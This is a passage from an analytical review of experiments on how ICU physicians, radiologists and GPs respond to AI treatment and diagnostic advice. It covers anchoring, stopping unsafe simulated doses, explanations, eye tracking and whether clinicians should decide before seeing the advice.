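Researchers cannot count cases of over-reliance when the right dose is unknown. Anchoring is just as hard to establish, because saying that a doctor adjusted too little assumes a dose the doctor should have reached. Changing a dose by 90 ml/h towards the AI's recommendation could be an improvement for one patient and a mistake for another.

Calculating the weight of advice requires each doctor's initial answer, though not a right answer. These doctors saw the advice from the start, so the experiment can't show how far any individual moved. An average shift could mean that every doctor moved a little or that a few copied the AI and the rest ignored it. There is some evidence for the second explanation. When a recommendation was higher than the average unaided dose, doctors' prescriptions became more varied, as one would expect if only some of them followed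 it. Lower recommendations made prescriptions less varied, perhaps because a dose can't fall below zero.

Researchers could still test whether an explanation persuades doctors regardless of the advice it supports. They could tell half the doctors that the AI recommends 100 ml/h for a patient and the other half that it recommends 300. Suppose the two groups prescribe 160 and 220 ml/h on average without an explanation, and 140 and 240 with one. The explanation would have widened the gap between them from 60 to 100. Moving towards the advice wouldn't prove anchoring, since doctors should move if they have reason to think the advice is informative. But if an explanation makes both 100 and 300 more convincing for the same patient, it isn't helping doctors tell good advice from bad.

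### Clinicians who took part of the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician using newer records from the same source. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system to think aloud as they made decisions about four real cases. Fifteen were senior physicians, and the others were physicians in specialist training or advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions.

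Every participant saw the displays in the same order, but the patients came in random order. The first case had no AI, and the second had a written AI recommendation. The third added a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced the patient's assignment to a group. The fourth replaced that chart with a chart of five treatment options, showing the AI's score for each and how often clinicians had chosen it for similar patients.

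For each drug, participants chose whether to start or increase it, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. Their choices for both drugs matched the AI's recommendation 33% of the time when they hadn't seen it and about 42% of the time when they had, whichever display they saw. With 24 decisions per display, that is a rise from eight matches to about ten. At that sample size, even a 28-percentage-point difference between two displays could fail to be statistically significant.

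The researchers sorted the participants into four groups by what they said while deciding.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions the AI did not influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore: keep to their own assessment | 7 | 21 of 21 |
| Negotiate: accept some parts of the advice and reject, change or delay others | 12 | 18 of 36 |
| Consider: accept the advice or override it | 3 | 6 of 9 |
| Rely: accept at least part of it every time | 2 | 0 of 6 |

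The AI had no apparent influence on 45 of the 72 decisions made with it. Experience did not predict the pattern, and both clinicians who relied on the AI were senior physicians.

Half of the participants negotiated. One physician agreed in principle with starting a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and add the drug if the patient hadn't responded within a couple of hours. Another clinician first accepted a vasopressor, then rechecked the record, saw that the patient had received no fluid, and decided to give some as well.

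An anchored doctor might write the same prescriptions as one who negotiates with the AI's advice. A doctor who moves halfway from their initial dose to the recommended one has a weight of advice of 0.5, whether they stopped there because of the patient's fluid balance or simply drifted towards the number on the screen. A clinician who negotiates, unlike one who is anchored, breaks the advice into parts and accepts or rejects each for a reason based on the patient.

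The two can also occur in the same decision. One physician was glad to leave the exact amount of fluid to the AI once they agreed on the general plan, calling it "one less decision that I have to tax myself [with]". This doctor reviewed the choice of treatment independently but was ready to accept the AI's dose, and so could have missed an error in it. The experiment would not have detected this, because it treated all increases in fluid as agreeing with each other. In one case the AI recommended only 75 ml over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her", but a clinician who ordered a litre would still have been counted as agreeing with the AI about fluid.

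Thinking aloud is also limited as evidence, because clinicians may not notice when they are being anchored. Explaining each step to a researcher may have made them more careful than they would be on a busy ward.

In the paper, participants using the AI matched the majority choice of the unaided senior physicians in 50% of decisions, down from 63%. Only 6 of the 36 decisions that departed from the majority choice fully matched the AI's recommendation. That number is low partly because the AI recommended the majority choice for two of the four patients, so for them any decision that departed from the majority choice also departed from the AI's recommendation. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the AI changed clinicians' decisions without persuading them to follow its advice.

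### More confidence, the same decisions

Participants rated the AI higher when they saw the chart of measurements with the written recommendation than when they saw the recommendation alone. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.8 points for usefulness and 1.1 points for how much the AI helped their confidence. But they accepted its advice no more often, and their confidence in their own treatment choices did not change significantly. The charts always came later, so part of the increase in ratings may reflect growing familiarity with the software.

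Comments on the chart suggest that some participants misread it. One physician had assumed the recommendation was based on the pressure in the large veins near the heart, but found a change in blood urea on the chart instead and spent effort guessing at the connection. Another asked why low blood urea should lead to fluid and not vasopressors, couldn't find an answer, and rejected the advice. There may have been no answer, because the chart, like the list in Nagendran's experiment, concerned the patient's assignment to a group, and a separate step determined the treatment. A clinician who rejects the advice for this reason may be right to reject it, but the chart doesn't give a sound reason for doing so.

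Eleven of the 24 participants said they would want to examine the patient before deciding, for instance by using ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded. Such an examination would be an independent review that produced information the AI didn't have. Participants could not examine a patient on a screen, so the experiment may have made them depend on the AI more than they would at the bedside.

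*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a later study by the same group, suggests that AI can also prompt physicians to consider a treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 25 physicians in specialist training four complex sepsis cases and varied what the AI displayed. For one patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw an AI display considered giving them, and nine of those twelve did. Of the six physicians who had no AI, one considered them. The difference in how many considered diuretics could be chance (p = 0.07 by a rough calculation), but it fits the theory of Pham and colleagues that advice works by bringing an option to mind. They worry that advice crowds out other options, whereas here it added one.

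The same study compared two ways of describing a patient. The researchers saw no influence from a list of measurements typical of similar patients, which resembles the explanation Nagendran tested, but a list of the patient's unusual features did have an effect. For one patient, this list flagged a history of heart-valve disease, although her notes said that a recent scan had found none. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag searched her record for other signs of heart trouble, decided that the old problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the flag implied. Five physicians are very few, but the result suggests that telling doctors what is unusual about a patient may prompt more checking than telling them what is typical.

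### Explanations that disagree

Different methods can give different explanations of the same output. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about these differences. The alerts come from software that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to deteriorate. In two scenarios, the interviewees saw a correct alert with two lists of its three main causes, each from a different method. In the first scenario, the vital sign that had set off the alert topped one list and was missing from the other. In the second, both lists included it but ranked it differently.

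The disagreement did not trouble them much. They cared more about whether the alert was accurate, and 12 of the 14 said that explanations should prompt a review of the patient, alongside everything else they knew. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", and then work out what was wrong. Three interviewees pointed out that different pieces of evidence can lead to the same decision. This is reasonable for an alert, since the clinician mainly needs to go and check the patient. Clinicians have to do more with a recommended dose, and one doctor reported being willing to trust such a system to list patients to see first but not to choose drugs or doses.

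Twelve interviewees also linked trust to whether the AI's output matched their own thinking. One doctor preferred one of the lists because "it fits with my ground truth". Judging explanations this way favours whatever the clinician already believes. A doctor who has wrongly settled on pneumonia would trust a list of reasons for pneumonia and distrust a list pointing to a heart problem.

These are opinions about a prototype from people who had not used AI-driven decision support at work, and Nagendran's results are a reason not to assume that opinions predict behaviour. Both alerts in the scenarios were also correct, so the study did not cover false alerts, the case that matters most for catching errors. Ignoring a poor explanation does no harm if the alert is correct, but if the alert is false, an implausible list of causes might be the only sign on the screen that something is wrong.

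## A simulated intensive-care ward with safe and unsafe advice

Doctors who prescribe on screen have no patient to examine. In 2022, a team at Imperial College London, including several of the researchers behind Nagendran's on-screen experiment, gave 38 intensive-care physicians something closer to a patient by having them do a ward round in a simulation suite. Paul Festor and his colleagues report the physicians' decisions in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*.

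Each physician entered the room, read a handover note and assessed the patient however they liked. They could examine a mannequin, watch a monitor with live vital signs, and read a paper chart of observations and blood results. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standard answers. The physician then chose doses of fluid and of the vasopressor noradrenaline for the next hour. They also rated their confidence and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves.

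The AI's recommended doses appeared only then, on a large screen by the bed, together with four explanations. The physician rated their agreement with the doses and answered the questions about dose, confidence and help again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically. The researchers had explained beforehand that a physician might disagree with a dose without considering it a danger to the patient.

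The researchers wrote a safe and an unsafe recommendation for each of six patients without using AI. Each physician saw four patients with safe advice, always including the first, and two with unsafe advice. Physicians were told that the supposed AI system had performed well on past patients' records but had not yet been tested on current patients.

| Patient | Safe advice: fluid (ml/h), noradrenaline (µg/kg/min) | Unsafe advice: fluid, noradrenaline |
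|---|---|---|
| Man of 50 with pneumonia | 900, none | 40, none |
| Woman of 84 with a urinary infection | 70, 0.09 | 5, 0.75 |
| Woman of 42 with COVID pneumonia | 50, 0.04 | 100, 0.54 |
| Man of 63 after surgery for a perforated colon | 236, 0.38 | 20, none |
| Woman of 33 with infected, leaking heart valves | 30, 0.02 | 278, 0.47 |
| Man of 29 with a fast-spreading soft-tissue infection | none, 0.19 | 377, 0.02 |

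Some of the unsafe doses would overtreat the patient, and others would withhold treatment. The woman with leaking heart valves already had trouble breathing, and 278 ml/h of fluid would probably make her breathing worse. It might do the same to the 70-year-old with heart failure.

### How often physicians stopped the AI

Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (about 63) and 29% of the 152 safe ones (about 44). The gap of 54 percentage points is strong evidence that they could tell the two kinds apart.

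The paper's abstract gives a larger gap, with clinicians rejecting 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. But the 92% includes cases in which the physician would not have stopped the AI but asked for a senior opinion, and the 29% excludes such cases. Physicians asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so they stopped the AI or asked for help for 36% to 65% of safe recommendations, depending on how often they did both. The 92% should be compared with that range.

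Festor and colleagues also test whether 92% is significantly higher than 83% (p = 0.08). The test means little, because counting requests for help as well as stops can only raise the figure.

These percentages are of recommendations, and the result is more worrying when we count physicians. Each physician saw two unsafe recommendations, so between 7 and 13 physicians must account for the 13 that nobody stopped. Between about a fifth and a third of the physicians would therefore have let at least one unsafe dose go ahead.

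### Is it a mistake to stop a safe dose?

In this experiment, "safe" meant only that neither dose was extreme. The 29% would be a high rate of under-reliance if every safe dose had also been the right dose, but a doctor can agree that a dose is safe and still prefer another. When the researchers tried out the cases on doctors from Imperial's critical care research group, the doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, which supports the labels as a guide to danger.

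For the man with pneumonia, the safe advice was 900 ml/h of fluid and no noradrenaline. In their notes on the case, the researchers accept either trying more fluid first or starting both treatments together. A physician who preferred the second plan might well have stopped the AI, and would not have been wrong.

The doses physicians chose also suggest that many disagreed with the safe advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analyse the 19 physicians whose gaze they could record. These physicians' final fluid doses differed from the AI's by an average of 171 ml/h when the advice was safe and 155 ml/h when it was unsafe. For noradrenaline, the differences were 0.04 and 0.30 µg/kg/min. So the safe fluid doses were no closer to what physicians wanted than the unsafe ones, and the unsafe advice looked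 wrong mainly because of its noradrenaline doses.

Some physicians may also have objected to automatic dosing in general. They had to say whether they would stop software from giving drugs by itself, and a cautious doctor might stop it even when the dose is reasonable.

Whether a stop was a mistake depends on what the physician would have given instead. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) could measure this because five sepsis experts had rated every available treatment for six complex patients. For each patient, the experts rated one to four treatments as optimal and at least three as likely to help. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, whereas always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment in only 31.8%.

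When the recommendation was poor, these physicians often moved to a neighbouring treatment, for example by keeping the fluid plan and changing the vasopressor plan. With a yes-or-no question about stopping the AI, this partial change would be recorded as rejection. Neighbouring treatments were optimal much more often than treatments further away. These physicians chose an optimal treatment more often than those without AI, who did so 47.1% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

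The Imperial team recorded the doses that physicians chose instead but had no expert ratings of them. The 29% is therefore a measure of how often physicians would override acceptable advice, and only an unknown share of it is under-reliance.

Frequent stops could still cause problems on a ward. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and physicians behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 35 safe doses for every unsafe one, and might come to see stopping the AI as a matter of personal preference. Patients would also do worse because of the stops if the AI's doses were better on average than the doctors' own. Festor and colleagues point out that such systems are meant to improve on current practice, so their best advice may sometimes look odd.

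### Doses that moved after the advice

Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of the 228 trials after seeing the AI's recommendation. The table shows the average changes among all 38 physicians and the remaining distance from the AI's dose among the 19 with gaze recordings. The last column gives a rough weight of advice, which is the average change divided by the sum of that change and the remaining distance. It assumes that physicians moved only towards the AI's dose.

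| Drug and advice | Average shift | Remaining distance | Rough weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, safe | 80 ml/h | 171 ml/h | 0.32 |
| Fluid, unsafe | 40 ml/h | 155 ml/h | 0.21 |
| Noradrenaline, safe | 0.01 µg/kg/min | 0.04 µg/kg/min | 0.20 |
| Noradrenaline, unsafe | 0.08 µg/kg/min | 0.30 µg/kg/min | 0.21 |

Festor and colleagues suggest that unsafe advice had less influence because it was so far from usual practice. The fluid doses fit this explanation, but noradrenaline doses shifted eight times as far after unsafe advice as after safe advice. Physicians seem to have moved about a fifth of the way towards the recommended dose in both cases, which is a large change when that dose is extreme. A shift of 0.08 is nearly the whole safe dose for the 84-year-old. The researchers also found no significant difference in the weight of advice between safe and unsafe recommendations.

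A few physicians copying the AI could have produced most of this shift, even though it looks like anchoring. Before the unsafe advice appeared, physicians' noradrenaline doses differed from it by about 0.38 on average. If physicians fully adopted the AI's dose in the 17% of cases where they did not stop it, and kept their original dose in the rest, the average shift would be 0.17 × 0.38, or about 0.065. Anchoring would be the better explanation if physicians who stopped the AI had also moved towards its dose. Other researchers could check this because the team has published its data.

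### Asking a senior colleague

Before any advice appeared, physicians wanted senior help or a second opinion in 40% of all trials. This rose to 57% after unsafe advice (p = 0.016) and fell to 36% after safe advice, though the fall could be due to chance. Unsafe advice evidently made some physicians less sure of what to do.

Physicians with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked 70% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations (79% compared with 83%) but stopped or escalated slightly more (94% compared with 91%). Neither of the last two differences was significant.

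Requests for help were a weaker safeguard than the 92% suggests. The percentages imply that physicians asked for help about 43 times after unsafe advice, and 36 of those requests came from physicians who would have stopped the AI anyway. The other seven came in the 13 cases where the unsafe dose would have gone ahead. Physicians who missed the danger therefore asked for help about as often (54%) as those who saw it (57%). Those who missed it probably asked because the patient was difficult, as many physicians had before the advice appeared.

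There is some evidence that doses shifted most among physicians who asked for help. For one patient, unsafe advice clearly shifted noradrenaline doses across the whole group, but no shift was apparent among those who didn't ask. That group was smaller, however, which also makes a shift harder to see.

No senior colleague ever arrived in the simulation. Festor and colleagues reasonably assume that one would most likely have rejected the unsafe dose, but senior physicians in the experiment let 17% of such doses go ahead. Help may also be hard to find when a doctor most needs it. Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed a newly qualified London doctor for *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*. Discussing night shifts, when fewer staff are available, the doctor said they would follow the AI only if its advice was sensible and matched their own view, and that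 they would rather have a colleague's opinion.

### The nurse's challenge

After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried to change the physician's mind. Her three scripted attempts dealt with the amount of data behind the AI, the value of new technology and the legal risk. She argued against the physician's decision, whether it was to stop the AI or to let it continue. If the physician had decided to stop it, for example, she might ask whether they were sure, given that the AI had seen thousands more patients than they had.

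In 36 of 38 cases, the physician kept their original decision. The other two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe dose to allowing it. This result is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 18%, so the experiment shows that such persuasion can happen but not how common it is.

The nurse's arguments could have applied to any patient. She never said that the dose would fill a particular patient's lungs with fluid or leave their blood pressure too low, so the challenge tested social pressure more than reasoning. It also came after the physician had given an answer aloud, which people don't like to take back. The nurse might have had more influence if, before the physician decided, she had remarked that the AI was usually right.

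None of the physicians who had allowed an unsafe dose changed their minds when the nurse argued against it. There were probably only six or seven of them, but their response makes it seem less likely that a general warning about AI will lead doctors to recheck its advice. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had a similar result with videos about the pitfalls of AI.

### Where the physicians looked

The 38 physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, but the glasses worked reliably for only 19 of them. The published percentages imply that these were 13 of the 17 junior physicians and only 6 of the 21 senior ones, so the gaze results come mostly from junior physicians. Festor and colleagues nevertheless see no evidence that the missing recordings biased the sample.

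After the advice appeared, physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two, assuming the second row gives the average for a single explanation.

| Average number of fixations | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Each of the four explanations | 75 | 94 |
| Rest of the AI screen | 404 | 586 |

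The increase in fixations on the whole screen was significant (p = 0.002), but the increase on the explanations was not. Each of the four explanations received 19 extra fixations, for a total of 76, or about 30% of the 258 extra fixations on the screen. Nagendran and colleagues nevertheless attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself. The explanations' share of attention fell only slightly, from 43% to 39%.

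A rough 95% interval for the change per explanation runs from 4 fewer fixations to 42 more. Physicians may have paid the explanations no extra attention, or looked at them 50% more. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect a difference. They also compared the two conditions as if different people had taken part in each, which probably made the test less sensitive.

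A website that copies trial registrations lists the proportion of time spent on explanations as a secondary outcome of the study (Syfrah, 2022). A proportion would have been the better measure, since a physician who questions a strange dose looks at the screen for longer and so fixates more often on everything there.

Physicians did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues see no outward sign that the physicians were trying to work out what was wrong with the unsafe advice. Perhaps they had no need to, because they had examined the patient and chosen their own dose only minutes earlier. A doctor who has just decided on 0.1 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline can reject 0.75 from memory.

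There is too little data to tell whether physicians who allowed an unsafe dose looked back less than those who stopped it, which would be more worrying. Physicians allowed an unsafe dose in 13 cases, and the study recorded gaze for half of the physicians.

Gaze is also hard to interpret as a sign of persuasion, because physicians looked longest at the advice they were most likely to reject. A long look at the AI's answer may be a sign of doubt.

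### Four explanations on one screen

The four explanations imitated real ones for reinforcement-learning systems. The first described in words how much better the system predicted the recommended doses would turn out than the alternatives. The second gave the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death. The third listed the five measurements that had supposedly mattered most, and the fourth showed the three past patients with the most influence on the advice.

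Nagendran and colleagues found that physicians looked at the explanations between 3.3 and 6.1 times as much as they would have by chance, adjusting for the size of each area. The explanation showing past patients drew the most attention relative to its size but received the lowest rating for usefulness, 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, while physicians rated the explanations as a whole at 3.2. It also required the most reading, and people look longer at text than at a simple chart whether or not it helps them.

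Physicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with how much they looked at the explanation for any of the four explanations. The researchers conclude that self-reports alone miss important parts of how people use explanations. That may be true, but with 19 people a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. A good explanation may also need only a glance, in which case gaze and ratings would not match even if both were accurate.

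Physicians blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's output (23.7 times a minute) as when looking at the chart, monitor or patient (12.0 times). People tend to blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may have read the AI's output less intently. But they were also answering questions while it was on the screen, and talking could have affected their blinking.

### Do explanations fail to rescue decisions?

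Doctors did not clearly pay more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. If explanations help doctors catch errors, doctors should look at them more when a dose seems wrong. Nagendran and colleagues therefore see no sign that the explanations prevented bad decisions, and they question their use as a safeguard.

The experiment gave the explanations little chance to help physicians. For each patient, the same four explanations accompanied the safe and the unsafe advice. Those for the 84-year-old patient were identical whether the AI recommended 0.09 or 0.75 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline. A physician could learn something from them only by noticing that they didn't fit the dose. The results are therefore evidence about whether physicians turn to explanations when a dose looks wrong, but they show very little about whether an informative explanation would have helped.

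The study also had no group that received advice without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations raised or lowered the 83%. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, a copy of the registration, lists a single group of 38 physicians. Even if half of the 76 unsafe recommendations had come without explanations, a difference of less than about 17 percentage points would not have been statistically significant.

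The researchers cite a study of laypeople as evidence that explanations can persuade regardless of their content. In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) asked participants to predict pupils' exam grades, showed them an AI's prediction and let them revise their own. The AI was good or poor, and its prediction came with a good explanation, a poor one or none. Nagendran and colleagues summarise the result as showing that people moved further towards the AI's prediction when it came with an explanation, but that the explanation's quality made no apparent difference. Participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a reason to follow the advice.

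The experiment by Shafti and colleagues comes closer to testing anchoring than anything in the simulated ward, but its poor explanations may not have looked poor. Each was the explanation for the other AI's prediction about the same pupil. Both AIs had learned from the same school records, so the two explanations could have looked much alike, leaving participants no reason to distrust the wrong one. An early analysis also had only 167 people in 12 conditions, or about 14 in each. The doctors in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues did respond to the quality of explanations, but they were judging heat maps, and a bad heat map can be obvious.

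The extreme doses are another reason for caution, as Festor and colleagues accept that their definition of unsafe may have inflated the stopping rate. A doctor doesn't need an explanation to reject eight times the sensible dose, so explanations could add little. They might matter more for a moderately wrong dose, where the doctor is unsure and looks for a reason to accept or reject it. One senior doctor interviewed by Rahman and colleagues said that a plausible explanation would make them "rethink", which is good if the AI is right but dangerous if it is wrong.

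Clinicians are much less selective when bad advice is believable. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, physicians chose the AI's exact treatment 26.8% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 8.0% of the time when they didn't. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested combinations of AI recommendations and explanations on nurses who had to recognise emergencies. According to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, but performance fell sharply when a prediction was wrong. Most of the participants were students, which may account for some of the fall.

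Physicians would probably stop fewer recommendations in a real ward than in the simulation for other reasons too. In the simulation, they had no time pressure and no other patients waiting, and a third of the advice was unsafe. After every recommendation, someone asked them whether they would stop it, which encourages them to look for danger. The task was also unfamiliar, because intensive-care doctors normally set a blood pressure target and let the nurse adjust the dose.

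Nagendran and colleagues propose six conditions, in which safe and unsafe advice each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none. With six patients, every physician could see each condition once. The most useful test of anchoring would compare an unsafe dose alone with the same dose and a convincing explanation. The unsafe dose would have to be one a tired doctor might accept, perhaps 0.2 µg/kg/min for the 84-year-old instead of 0.75.

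## Reading first or seeing the AI first: order and display

Physicians in the simulated ward chose their own doses before seeing the AI's recommendations. This may be why they stopped most of the unsafe ones, but the study had no comparison group that saw the recommendations from the start. Other researchers have varied the order. If early advice anchors clinicians, letting them decide first should protect them. Pham and colleagues recommend both this and having clinicians think of at least one plausible alternative before they see any advice or explanation.

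Sequential reading, or using AI as a "second reader", is already common in radiology. Many approved products work this way, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*.

### Dog X-rays in one step or two

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and said whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers, clicked a button to reveal the output, and could then change their answers. The output was a percentage for each finding, with a red triangle beside any finding at 60% or more. It included no explanation, so the experiment tests only the timing of the advice.

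| Measure | AI from the start | Reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists called present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a second opinion on a finding they saw but the AI did not flag | 11% | 6% |
| Wanted a second opinion on a finding that they and the AI both reported | 1% | 3% |

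The accuracy figures for right and wrong advice cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. The difference in overall agreement was significant (p = 0.04), but the test was one-sided, meaning it counted a difference in only one direction, which makes significance easier to reach.

The red triangles allow a cleaner test of anchoring. A finding that the AI puts at 59% hardly differs from one at 61%, but only the one at 61% gets a triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who read first reported 25% and 40%. They rarely changed an answer after seeing the triangles, so most of their 15-point jump probably reflects real differences between the findings. The other group's jump was 13 points larger, and that difference is a better estimate of the triangle's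 effect than the full 28 points.

The radiologists who read first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Nearly all the changes were towards the AI, but they covered about 5% of the cases where these radiologists had disagreed with it. The AI was right on 94% of all findings, more than either group of radiologists, so those who read first kept some wrong answers that the AI had right. They may have anchored on their own first answers.

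Requests for a second opinion are harder to judge. When radiologists saw a critical finding that the AI did not flag, they asked for a second opinion 22% of the time if the AI was shown from the start and 9% of the time if they read first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists who saw the AI from the start considered its output more seriously. Alternatively, the missing triangle may have made them doubt a correct reading. A colleague's opinion would be a useful safeguard in either case, but these rates are imprecise because some participants never asked for one.

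### Why less agreement isn't better judgement

A radiologist who rejected advice at random would agree with the AI less often and make more mistakes. Better judgement means rejecting wrong advice more often without rejecting more correct advice. The radiologists who read first were 4 points more accurate when the AI was wrong but 2 points less accurate when it was right, so there is little sign they were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

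Overall accuracy is also a crude measure here, because only 7% of the possible findings were present and software that never flagged anything would have been right 93% of the time. Of the findings this AI flagged, 52% were present. When the AI was right, the radiologists who read first raised more false alarms (6% compared with 4%) but missed fewer real findings (8% compared with 11%). If a finding is dangerous, missing fewer cases could be worth the extra false alarms.

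Suppose the four accuracy figures for right and wrong advice describe one radiologist who reads 1,000 findings with a weak AI and another 1,000 with a strong one.

| Order | Correct with an AI that is right 50% of the time | Correct with an AI that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI from the start | 500 × 0.96 + 500 × 0.62 = 790 | 900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.62 = 926 |
| Reading first | 500 × 0.94 + 500 × 0.66 = 800 | 900 × 0.94 + 100 × 0.66 = 912 |

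Reading first produces 10 more correct answers than seeing the AI first when the AI is weak and 14 fewer when it is strong, although the radiologist's response to right advice, and to wrong advice, is the same with both AIs. By the same logic as the net-effect formula, the two orders produce the same number of correct answers when the AI is right two-thirds of the time.

The break-even point is very uncertain. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, when the AI is wrong, reading first could make radiologists anywhere from 5 points less accurate to 13 points more accurate. A real radiologist would probably also notice that the weak AI was often wrong and start to ignore it, which would reduce the benefit of reading first.

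### Making people commit to an answer

The best-known evidence for reading first comes from laypeople. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing", designs that interrupt a quick decision and make people think. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

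Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. The rest used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the AI's output, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Measure | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
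| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points (p = 0.003). But participants were still much less accurate on meals where the AI was wrong than people with no AI, and their accuracy on all meals barely improved. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. The gain on wrong advice came with a loss on right advice, as it did with the dog X-rays.

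Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three forcing designs together and found no significant differences among them, so the results don't show that answering first is what helps. A 30-second wait may help as much. People also tended to handle the AI's errors worst with the designs they liked and trusted most, which is a problem for a hospital that needs its staff to accept the software. Forcing improved performance on complete answers, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, mainly among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

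Forcing designs may not work for harder judgements. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three such designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

### Early suggestions that helped doctors

General practitioners made more accurate diagnoses with early suggestions in an experiment by Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*. Each of the 297 doctors diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. They read a short introduction and then asked for whatever history, examination findings and test results they wanted. Each patient's disease resembled a more common one. For example, a clot in the lung could look like a chest infection.

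One group worked unaided. Another saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, and a third saw a list only after giving a diagnosis. The early list averaged 17 diagnoses in random order and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The late list left out diagnoses that the doctor's questions had ruled out.

| Suggestions | Correct diagnoses (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None | 63% (60 to 67) |
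| Early | 69% (66 to 73) |
| Late | 65% (62 to 70) |

Early suggestions helped significantly (p = 0.027), while the improvement with late ones could easily be due to chance. The researchers argue that a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis is less open to new ones and may already have skipped the questions that would point to them. If so, anchoring on one's own first idea is a reason to show suggestions early. Doctors who saw suggestions early asked about as many questions and took about as long as the others, so there was no sign that the suggestions shortened their examination of the case.

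The experiment is weaker evidence that early suggestions beat late ones. Kostopoulou and colleagues compared each kind with no suggestions, and by a rough calculation, the 4-point gap between the two could be due to chance. The early list also always included the right diagnosis. A list that left it out might have narrowed the doctors' thinking, as the ranked lists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment may have done.

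A list of seventeen diagnoses in random order is also very different from the single word "pneumonia" on an X-ray, because it favours no diagnosis and brings to mind several that the doctor might not have considered. The result is therefore compatible with Pham and colleagues' theory. For the 70-year-old with heart failure, seeing a list with both pneumonia and heart failure early could help the doctor, even though seeing a box marked "pneumonia" early could lead to a worse reading.

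Timing mattered less in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, a Canadian experiment with 67 medical students, 62 residents and 61 practising doctors. According to pslhub's 2021 summary, software that suggests diagnoses made participants more likely to reach the right diagnosis whether they used it early or late.

### Recent trials with clinicians

A language model can respond to the doctor's answer as well as supply its own. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a customised GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to two orders. In one, physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they answered first, pasted the case and their answer into the software, and could revise their answer after reading the AI's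 response. In both orders, the software offered a comparison of the two analyses, with comments for and against each diagnosis.

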